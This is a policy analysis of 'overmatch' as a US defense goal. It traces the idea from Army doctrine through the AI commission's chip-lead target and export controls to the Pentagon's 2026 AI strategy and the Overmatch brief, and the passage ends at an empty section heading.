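# Technological overmatch as a goal in US–China AI competition

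## What overmatch means in US defense planning

Overmatch is a term from US defense planning for a military advantage so large that the opponent cannot respond effectively. In 2014 the US Army built it into its main statement of how it would fight, and in 2017 the White House made it a national goal. American officials and strategists have since applied the idea, sometimes under other names, to the competition with China over artificial intelligence. Whether the idea makes sense there depends on how long a technical lead can last, whether the lead becomes an advantage in war, and how China responds. It also depends on what "overmatch" means, and US planners have never settled on one meaning.

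The current use of "overmatch" dates to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Quigley (2005) reported in *'Overmatch' is Watchword for Future Joint Force, Admiral Says* that a lessons-learned team at Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that studied how the services fought together, coined the term to describe the coalition's advantage over Iraq's conventional forces. Admiral Robert Willard, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, attributed that advantage mainly to how the services worked together. For instance, an enemy trying to break American air defenses faced aircraft, ships, ground fire and special forces supporting one air commander, and could find no single point to attack.

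### Overmatch, superiority, parity and denial

A tank battle shows how overmatch differs from parity and superiority. Suppose two tank companies meet on open ground. If each can spot and hit the other at two kilometers, they are at parity, and the outcome depends on skill, numbers and luck. If one company has better sights and loads faster, it has superiority. It will probably win, but the other company still shoots back and destroys some of its tanks. If one company has a drone overhead and a gun that hits at four kilometers, it can destroy the other before any enemy tank gets close enough to fire. It has overmatch because the enemy has no useful way to respond, whatever the size of the gap in equipment.

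The weaker company's one option is to stay in a town, where four-kilometer shots are rare. This removes most of the stronger company's advantage, even though neither side's equipment has changed.

People sometimes confuse overmatch with deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. Overmatch would achieve this, but much less may be enough. A country with plenty of mines and anti-ship missiles might persuade a far stronger navy not to attempt a landing, even if it could not beat that navy at sea.

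### The Army Operating Concept of 2014

The Training and Doctrine Command's *The U.S. Army Operating Concept* (2014) gives the Army's fullest account of overmatch. The command works out how the Army will fight in the future and what it will need. Its planners assumed from the start that American technological advantages were shrinking. They listed the "potential for overmatch" among five features of future warfare, meaning that potential enemies might achieve it too. Those enemies were investing in long-range precision weapons, air defenses, drones, malware and anti-satellite weapons.

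TRADOC's pamphlet defines overmatch twice. In the main text, it is the use of capabilities or tactics in a way that "renders an adversary unable to respond effectively". The glossary has a looser definition, in which capabilities or unique tactics are applied "with the intent to prevent or mitigate" the enemy's use of its own equipment or tactics, including equipment the enemy is only projected to have. This version requires only intent, and a force that merely blunted the enemy's weapons would meet it. Almost any weapons program could qualify under the looser wording, so the stricter one is more useful. Under both definitions, overmatch is something a force does to an opponent.

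TRADOC attributed overmatch to "powerful combinations of leadership, skilled Soldiers, and technology" and rejected the idea of "silver bullet" technologies. New equipment gives an advantage only when the Army also changes its organization, doctrine, training and personnel policies. The drone in the tank example helps little if the crews have never practiced with it, or if nobody can pass on its information in time. TRADOC added that complex equipment is harder to master quickly, so units have to be well prepared before a war begins.

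The planners also distrusted any single technology because others would soon have it. New technologies "change rapidly and transfer easily", they wrote, so the Army would have to field them faster to keep its ability to overmatch enemies. They doubted that the existing system could do so. In an appendix on risks, they complained that technology was already changing faster than the Pentagon could develop and buy equipment, and they blamed acquisition law, departmental regulations and rivalry between the services.

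If opponents can copy or counter most new equipment, a technical lead is temporary, and the Army has to keep renewing it. Combining equipment with well-trained units offers some protection, since an opponent can probably copy a sensor more easily than a unit that knows how to use it, but that protection lasts only until the opponent's training improves.

The plan already included AI and robotics, last in a list of eight technology areas, under the heading of autonomy-enabled systems. TRADOC expected ground robots to carry supplies, map tunnels under cities and keep watch in places soldiers could not reach, with one operator assigning tasks to a team of air and ground machines. AI would allow such systems to learn, and software would help leaders make rapid decisions. Robotics would make forces effective over wider areas and provide more "capabilities to maintain overmatch". All of these uses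 were meant to support soldiers, from the squad up to the brigade. TRADOC did not suggest that AI could decide a war by itself, or that leading the world in AI was itself a military goal.

### From force design to national goal

Lieutenant General H.R. McMaster links the Army's concept of overmatch to the White House. *Innovation, technology keys to Army maintaining 'overmatch'* (Leipold, 2015) reports on a talk he gave while running TRADOC's work on future forces. "We don't want any fair fights," he said, because a fair fight means barely winning, "and barely winning is an ugly proposition." He also warned that enemies would evade American strengths, disrupt them and copy them. Two years later he was President Trump's national security adviser, and *What to Make of Trump's National Security Strategy* (Inboden, 2017) credits him and two staff members, Nadia Schadlow and Seth Center, with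 developing and drafting the new strategy.

The *National Security Strategy* (White House, 2017) states that the United States must retain overmatch, which it defines as "the combination of capabilities in sufficient scale to prevent enemy success" and to keep Americans from ever being "in a fair fight". To retain overmatch, according to the strategy, the country must restore its ability to produce innovative capabilities, restore its forces' readiness for major war, and enlarge those forces so that they can fight on a sufficient scale, and for long enough, to win in a range of scenarios.

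Only the first of those requirements concerns technology, so anyone who cites the 2017 strategy in support of a purely technological lead leaves out most of what it asked for. The White House deliberately asked for more than technology. It argued that since the 1990s the United States had wrongly believed technology could make up for smaller forces, and that Americans had convinced themselves they would win every war quickly, from a distance and with few casualties. Meanwhile, it said, the government had cut the military to its smallest size since 1940 and had bought few new weapon systems for almost a decade.

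The purpose of overmatch also changed when the term moved from an Army pamphlet to a presidential strategy. The White House wrote that overmatch "strengthens our diplomacy" and lets the United States shape the international environment. An advantage can do that only if other governments know about it and expect it to last, so overmatch has to exist in peacetime, before there is an enemy to fight. TRADOC had sometimes written of "retaining" overmatch too, but in the national strategy it became mainly an advantage to hold.

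The White House also tied overmatch to deterrence by denial. The United States had to convince adversaries that it "can and will defeat them" and that force would not get them what they wanted, not just threaten to punish them. TRADOC had explained three years earlier that a determined attacker tries to reach its objective quickly, with little loss or expense, before the United States or its allies can respond. Retaliation then comes too late to stop it from succeeding.

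On the next page, however, the White House told the Pentagon to develop concepts and capabilities "to win without assured dominance" in the air, at sea, on land, in space and in cyberspace. This seems to conflict with a promise of no fair fights, but the two instructions can be reconciled if overmatch is local and temporary. A force that does not control the air over a whole region might still open a gap in the enemy's defenses for a few hours and overwhelm what lies behind it. The instructions are much harder to reconcile if overmatch means dominance everywhere, which planners were told not to count on.

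The Department of Defense (the Department of War since September 2025) turned the national strategy into defense policy in its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018). The department wrote that the United States had enjoyed uncontested or dominant superiority in every domain for decades, but that every domain was now contested. Much new technology would come from commercial companies, so rival states could get it too, which "risks eroding the conventional overmatch" to which the country had become accustomed. In response, the department planned to invest broadly in autonomy, AI and machine learning, and to adopt commercial breakthroughs rapidly for military use. It hoped to regain its edge partly through the same commercial technology that was weakening it, which can work only if the American military uses the technology sooner or better than others do.

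### Offset strategies

The bet on AI had begun a few years earlier as part of an offset strategy, which uses a technological lead to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) describes two Cold War precedents. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its key allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead. That threat became less believable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, and from the mid-1970s the Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. It hoped to use them to destroy the second wave of a Soviet invasion before it reached the front. Some planners saw a further benefit in making the Soviet Union strain its economy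 to keep up.

The Pentagon launched the Third Offset in November 2014 to offset Chinese and Russian capabilities with autonomy and AI. Gentile and colleagues equate this with creating "an overmatch" of those capabilities. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017 and later vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led the effort. Being outnumbered was no longer the main worry, as it had been in the Cold War. *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) records his view that China and Russia had nearly reached parity in theater-wide "battle networks", which link sensors, command systems and guided weapons. In his view, they had also invested heavily in ways to disrupt American networks, and they would start any war much closer to the fighting. Work wanted to put AI and autonomous systems into the American networks so that commanders could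 decide and act faster. The aim was conventional deterrence, and Work insisted, as TRADOC had, that new ways of organizing and operating mattered more than the technology.

Work told Eliason that the earlier generation of stealth aircraft, airborne radar and guided missiles had given the United States an advantage of 30 to 40 years, but that the new advantage would hold only "into the near future", because "we're in a world of fast followers". Matt Turpin, a former adviser to the military's vice chairman, told Gentile and colleagues a story that helps explain the difference. In the 1980s the United States could keep even a talking toy bear from the Soviet Union, because Soviet engineers might have learned something from its electronics. By the mid-2010s Chinese firms would have been supplying the parts. One official thought that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were in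 the car with us".

The historical case for offsets is also weaker than its supporters suggested. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset. Work and others popularized the sequence later, partly to win support inside the Pentagon. As Gentile and colleagues point out, no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested the first two offsets, so nobody knows whether the technology would have stopped one. Precision weapons and stealth aircraft were effective against Iraq, a far weaker opponent. The same historians thought it was too early to tell whether the Third Offset had offset anything, but they found that it had changed how the Pentagon thought about China and the technology industry, and they saw its main ideas in the 2018 strategy.

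### Winning a fight or staying ahead of everyone

Overmatch can therefore mean winning a particular fight or permanent superiority over every rival. TRADOC's main definition uses the narrower meaning, which also fits Joint Forces Command's original description of what had happened in Iraq. The wider meaning is nearly as old. In the speech that Quigley covered in 2005, Admiral Willard wanted American and coalition forces to "dominate every domain across every phase of war". The 2018 strategy's aim of "decisive advantages for any likely conflict" fell somewhere between the two.

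Critics of the 2017 strategy took "overmatch" in its wider sense. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson, in the essay collection that Inboden introduced, read the strategy as continuing the American policy, dating from the early 1990s, of opposing the rise of any peer competitor. Under that policy, the United States welcomed cooperation from other major powers on American terms and otherwise tried to overmatch them. On their reading, China and Russia now had to be "overmatched and contained". The language about diplomacy and shaping the international environment supports this reading, although the instruction to win without assured dominance counts against it, at least as a description of how the Pentagon was supposed to fight.

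The two meanings call for very different things from AI. A commander who has to stop an invasion fleet in one strait needs tools that work there and that the enemy cannot counter during the weeks that matter. War games and exercises can give some idea of whether the commander has them. A government that wants permanent superiority over China has to stay ahead in AI as a whole while China also improves, and it can never stop working to keep its lead.

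## The National Security Commission on AI and the lead in chips

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking to keep its lead in AI. American officials soon replaced this target with an open-ended aim, and later allowed chip sales to China that were inconsistent with that aim.

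Congress created the commission in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. The charter, quoted in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), told the members to look for ways to "maintain a technological advantage" in AI, so Congress had already chosen the aim and left the commission to find the means. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, who had led the Third Offset, was vice chair. The other 13 members included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell cloud computing. The Microsoft and Google members abstained on two chapters, about the Pentagon's digital foundations and public investment in AI research, because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported.

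### What the commission argued

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that within the next decade, the US armed forces could lose their military-technical advantage unless they adopted AI faster, and China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader if current trends continued. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications.

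Above all, the commission called for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines an AI-ready force as one whose members have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to set readiness goals and design a joint warfighting network by the end of 2021, and to retire weapons ill-suited to AI-enabled war. They considered the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, also proposed spending at least $8 billion a year on military AI research.

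AI readiness is a standard for the Pentagon alone, and the department could be ahead of China or behind it whether or not it meets that standard. The chip target is relative to China, so whether the United States meets it depends as much on Chinese chip factories as on American policy.

### Advantage and overmatch

The commissioners usually wrote of advantage, leadership or winning rather than "overmatch". The word is absent from the executive summary but appears in a footnote to the draft's chapter on the Pentagon's digital foundations. There, NSCAI praises small teams that pair programmers with soldiers and urges the department to expand them so that American forces "maintain overmatch in the long-term".

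Advantage and overmatch are both relative to an opponent, and both can disappear when the opponent improves. But an advantage can be small, like that of the tank company with better sights, and a country may lead in a technology that its military never uses. The commissioners, like the Army's planners before them, knew that technology alone was not enough. They wrote in the draft that the militaries that gained most from new technology had historically been "the best adopters and integrators rather than the best technologists".

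The commission came closest to the idea of overmatch when it wrote that, without better AI systems and better concepts for using them, American forces would be "outmatched and paralyzed by the complexity of battle". Its goal was therefore partly to keep the United States from being overmatched, which takes a smaller lead than overmatching China would.

The commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), uses the word more freely. Schmidt chairs SCSP, and *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, 2025) lists Work and Nadia Schadlow, who helped draft the 2017 National Security Strategy, among its advisers. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* says changes in warfare now threaten American strengths, including "military overmatch."

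### Two generations ahead

Chipmakers move to a new generation of manufacturing process every two or three years. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area, which lets a chip do more calculations with the same electricity. Companies name the generations in nanometers, although the figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production at 7 nanometers in 2018, 5 nanometers in 2020, 3 nanometers at the end of 2022 and 2 nanometers in late 2025. Two generations therefore take roughly five years. If each generation fits 1.7 times as many transistors into the same area, two generations fit almost three times as many.

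The commissioners chose chips partly because they doubted that anyone could contain algorithms. In an interview for Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), Schmidt said that governments can control exports of hardware much more easily than algorithms, which inevitably spread across borders. Advanced chip factories need machines that only a few companies make, most of them in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The most capable AI systems need enormous computing power, so a shortage of chips would hold back even a country whose researchers knew every algorithm.

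The commission wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most important machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories can print fairly small circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer, ruins more chips, and gets harder with each generation. The controls were meant to make catching up slow and expensive while the leaders kept advancing, which required the allies to take part.

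The United States did not hold the lead in chips itself. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant in Taiwan, across 110 miles of water from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. They asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. At the launch, according to a report that the consulting firm WestExec reproduced, Work said the country was "110 miles away" from going from two generations ahead to perhaps two behind. If China took Taiwan, the lead could reverse even if Chinese engineering did not improve.

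Work's remark also shows that the commission was asking the country to keep a lead it already had. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, about five years behind TSMC. G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told ITIF that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. The gap had barely changed since before export controls existed, so it is hard to credit them with it, although it might have narrowed without them.

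### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the two-generation target in September 2022, at a summit that SCSP had organized. He said the old approach had been to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Officials can never finish pursuing this goal, whereas they could check whether they had met the earlier target. Sullivan's version is therefore much closer to the wide meaning of overmatch, permanent superiority over a rival.

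Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment rules covered factories producing logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers and below, a level TSMC had reached in 2015. Washington was now trying to keep China well over two generations behind.

The rules on finished chips were easy to design around. They covered a chip only if its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips both exceeded set limits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the links on one product and kept selling it in China under a new name. The department closed this gap in October 2023. It now scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, with a main limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations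 per second, for a score of roughly 2,400.

The Trump administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales, and in July it reversed that decision. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

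Nvidia and its supporters in the administration argue that a ban on sales to China gives Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, a protected home market, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Opponents of the sales answer that China cannot make enough good chips of its own, so every H200 adds to the computing power its laboratories can use. Both could be right, because the sales help Chinese AI developers immediately, while any harm to Huawei would take years to appear.

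Smuggling also weakens the controls. In June 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, on the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three more people with diverting servers containing restricted chips to China.

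### How large the lead is

The size of the American lead depends heavily on what is measured. In chip manufacturing, the lead is still several years. TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone in December 2025 and found a processor made with SMIC's latest process, which was more advanced than 7 nanometers but well behind TSMC's 5-nanometer process. TSMC was then starting production at 2 nanometers. Measured in process generations, the lead exceeded the commission's two, though it was still largely Taiwan's.

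The US lead in finished AI chips appears to be widening. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chip specifications and published plans. He estimated that Nvidia's best chip had about five times the performance of Huawei's and projected that it would have 17 times by 2027. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips delivered more computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip rack but used about four times as much electricity.

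Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assembled a database of large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the database and China had about 15 percent. The database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their capacity. The count also predates the H200 sales.

The American lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is a matter of months. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese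 models take to match each American score. In January 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Press reports in August 2026 put the lag at about six months for models and years for chips.

Epoch AI compares released models, so its figure would understate the American lead if American laboratories were holding back stronger systems than Chinese laboratories were. Even so, an American lead of several years in chips has produced a lead of well under a year in AI models.

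### How followers shorten the lead

Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker model to produce similar text. The weaker model learns from worked solutions and skips much of the expensive trial and error that produced them.

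DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

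A company can distill a competitor's model through an ordinary customer account. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it is hard to say how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' progress. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it is much more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

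Open-weight releases spread capability more directly. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or modify the model without paying to train it again. Export controls cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have already copied. DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and American developers can also build on Chinese releases.

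Export controls on chips therefore limit how many models China can train and run more than they limit what its best model can do. That could still matter in a war if the side with more computing power can run far more AI systems at once.

### The Chinese threat and the danger of escalation

Supporters thought the commission had met a real need. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed its work as the start of a national technology strategy. Critics thought the commissioners had exaggerated the danger. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* argued that they had revived the Cold War claim of a weapons "gap", with China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of bombers and missiles. It doubted that AI would decide future battles, and warned that the plan would fuel an arms race and turn research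 universities into outposts of the Pentagon.

The later evidence partly supports the critics. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, which suggests the United States was not about to lose its lead. But the commission's warning had a deadline of 2031 and assumed that existing trends would continue. Those trends changed when Congress approved $39 billion in chip manufacturing subsidies in 2022, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had requested, and the export controls followed. The warning may have been exaggerated, or it may have helped prevent what it predicted.

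NSCAI conceded in the draft that unchecked use of AI-enabled weapons around the world "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". Systems might fail, interact in untested ways, or misread the other side's signals, and faster fighting would leave less time to de-escalate. An American lead does not remove any of these dangers, because a badly tested Chinese system could cause the same escalation.

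The commission replied that holding back would be worse, because people without AI could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks directed by machines. It also opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because governments had not agreed on what to ban, inspectors would need access to secret weapons code, and the commissioners expected Russia and China to break their promises.

The commissioners proposed narrower measures instead. Klare recounts that arms-control experts had urged several of these on them in November 2020. The commissioners recommended that the United States talk to Russia and China about AI in crises, consider automatic "tripwires" that stop escalation until a human approves it, and seek a shared commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They admitted that nobody could verify such a commitment, but thought it could still reduce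 each side's fear of the other's systems. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons use in November 2024.

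## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy

At the start of 2026, American developers led their Chinese rivals in frontier models by about seven months. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wanted to turn that lead into an advantage in battle. He set out his plan in a six-page memorandum signed on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote mostly of "Military AI Dominance" and used "overmatch" only once, in a paragraph about system design. He argued that in "the AI arms race" the military had to be able to replace parts of its systems as fast as commercial companies do "to maintain overmatch".

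A targeting program, for example, might use one company's model to read intelligence reports and another's to recognize vehicles in photographs. If the connections between the parts are open and documented, the Pentagon can install a better model without waiting for the original contractor to rebuild the program. Hegseth expected every model to become outdated quickly and wanted to gain an advantage by replacing models faster than an enemy could adapt.

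### Why Hegseth measured speed

Hegseth listed the American strengths he wanted to exploit: computing power, innovative models, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations. He thought no other military could replicate the data. But these strengths help soldiers only once the military uses them, and he called the data advantage "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it".

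How long the American military keeps a lead in AI depends partly on how quickly the Pentagon deploys new models compared with China's military. Suppose Chinese developers match each American model after seven months. If both militaries can use new models immediately, the American military has the better model for seven months. If the Pentagon takes one month to deploy it and the Chinese military still takes none, the lead shrinks to six months. If the Pentagon takes eight months, the lead is gone before any American soldier benefits. If both militaries take a year, the lead is seven months again.

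Hegseth therefore called adoption rates and cycle time, the time each round of improvement takes, "decisive variables". He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deployed their systems. He also asked for measures of "mission impact" and told commanders to develop tactics alongside the software, which partly addresses the Army's 2014 warning against silver bullets. But impact is much harder to measure than days or users, and the Pentagon could meet every deadline with models that do little to help it win.

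### The orders

The memorandum created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of combat against enemies who use AI |
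| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results planners can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for office work |

Hegseth also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, could waive any requirement not set by statute, including rules on testing and certification. Offices that refused to share data had seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use".

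### Speed against reliability

Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, a term AI researchers use for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. An imperfectly aligned system might invent a source to complete an intelligence report, or produce a long list of targets when the commander wanted a short, accurate one.

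There is a good case for his judgment. A process that takes two years to approve software will approve only obsolete models, and soldiers may find faults in daily use that testers missed. Many military tasks are also harmless office work, where someone can correct a mistake the next day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. Like the AI commission, they think using a technology widely matters more than having the most advanced version first.

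Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon removed the old checks before it had built new ones. Unlike a conventional program, which does one job and stays the same after testing, a general-purpose model does many jobs, and its next version may fail in different ways. Thirty days leaves little time to find out how. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test in which frontier models invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. That test dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the wide range is a reason to test each model on the job it will do. They also warn that operators tend to defer to a fluent machine and may stop using it once it has misled them, in which case fast deployment would have slowed adoption.

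The Pentagon was short of people to do this checking. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The office responsible for the safe use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. Some of this neglect predates Hegseth's memorandum, since the plan's working council had stopped meeting in late 2024.

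In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that repeated the one-month deadline and made reliability and control one of its four pillars. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not make any office responsible for reliability and control or direct any money to them.

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the task. Hegseth set the same deadline for travel forms and target lists, even though a mistake in a target list can kill people and one in a travel form wastes a few minutes.

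### What the Pentagon had delivered by late 2026

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the Pentagon's main AI system for planning strikes grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon also claimed a 1,775 percent increase in AI use. But Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, found that fewer than half of the department's employees used AI, and that nobody had yet shown whether the resulting work was good.

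The projects went more slowly. The first demonstrations were due in July, and Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the department had missed the deadline and had not reported the projects' status. GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials promised that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, almost nine months later. They were cleared only for sensitive but unclassified data, not for "all classification levels".

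Claude never arrived because Hegseth's aim of getting the best models quickly conflicted with his aim of getting them without restrictions on lawful use. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. On May 1 the department cleared seven more suppliers for its most secret networks, which made it less dependent on any one company. In August a federal judge ruled that the actions against Anthropic were illegal.

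Computing power was another obstacle. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers. America's computing power is mostly commercial and much of the country's combat data is secret, so the Pentagon cannot easily combine two of the strengths on Hegseth's list. Mazol was asking Congress to pay for government-owned data centers.

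In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", although *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reported no change in its mission. The Pentagon was still planning a larger reorganization. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the memo's deadlines for setting up the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

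### The Overmatch brief

A month before Hegseth signed his memorandum, the New York Times reported on the "Overmatch brief", a classified assessment by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. In it, the United States was the side at risk of being overmatched. According to Slate's *This Newspaper Editorial Should Be Making Pentagon Leaders Sweat* (2025), the office presented it in 2021, and White House officials received a version as recently as 2025. Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025, though Breaking Defense (2025) noted that he also asked for a plan to rebuild it.

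The brief reportedly found that China could destroy American fighters, large warships and satellites early in a war over Taiwan. The Independent's *Top secret US report warns American forces would be drastically outmatched* adds that the United States relied on expensive weapons while China could produce cheaper ones rapidly, and that American industry could not make enough munitions for a long war. The brief also identified choke points in American supply chains. One official recalled a colleague turning pale in 2021 after learning that China had "redundancy after redundancy" for every American trick.

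Because the brief is secret, outsiders cannot check its assumptions. They do not know which war games it drew on, whether Japan fought alongside the United States in them, or how reliable the planners assumed Chinese missiles to be. The brief's contents are also uncertain. The Independent attributes a passage about the vulnerability of a $13 billion aircraft carrier to the brief, while the Taipei Times attributes much the same argument to the newspaper's editorial board. The board conceded that "war games can be wrong", as quoted in *Is the US Military Overmatched?* (2025) on the conservative blog Hot Air.

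Hegseth said before he took office that the United States loses "every time" in the Pentagon's war games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, simulated an invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a study published in 2023, and the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most runs. They still usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and American forces ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. Both sets of games point to a shortage of munitions.

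### What better models could fix

Better AI can help find targets faster, but it doesn't supply more missiles. Suppose a force has 3,000 long-range missiles and fires one at each target it finds. At 100 targets a day, the missiles last a month, but if AI helps the force find 300 a day, they run out in ten days. That could be enough if the strikes stop an invasion in that time, but in a longer war the force needs factories more than faster software. Asia Times cites a 2024 CSIS estimate that China was producing weapons in key areas five to six times as fast as the United States. After the war with Iran, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concluded that the depleted American arsenal could no longer deter an attack on Taiwan.

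AI might help indirectly. The Council wants the United States to build "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Software that lets one operator direct many drones would make these weapons more useful. AI can also help with supplies. During the Iran war, technical specialists built dozens of trial applications alongside staff at the military's transport headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The head of Air Force special operations credited another AI tool with saving "a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

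These uses address the weaknesses described in the brief more directly than faster targeting does, but the Pentagon has less experience with them. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said at the same conference as Mazol that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not good at connecting its data on supplies and procurement to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

### Maven in the Iran war

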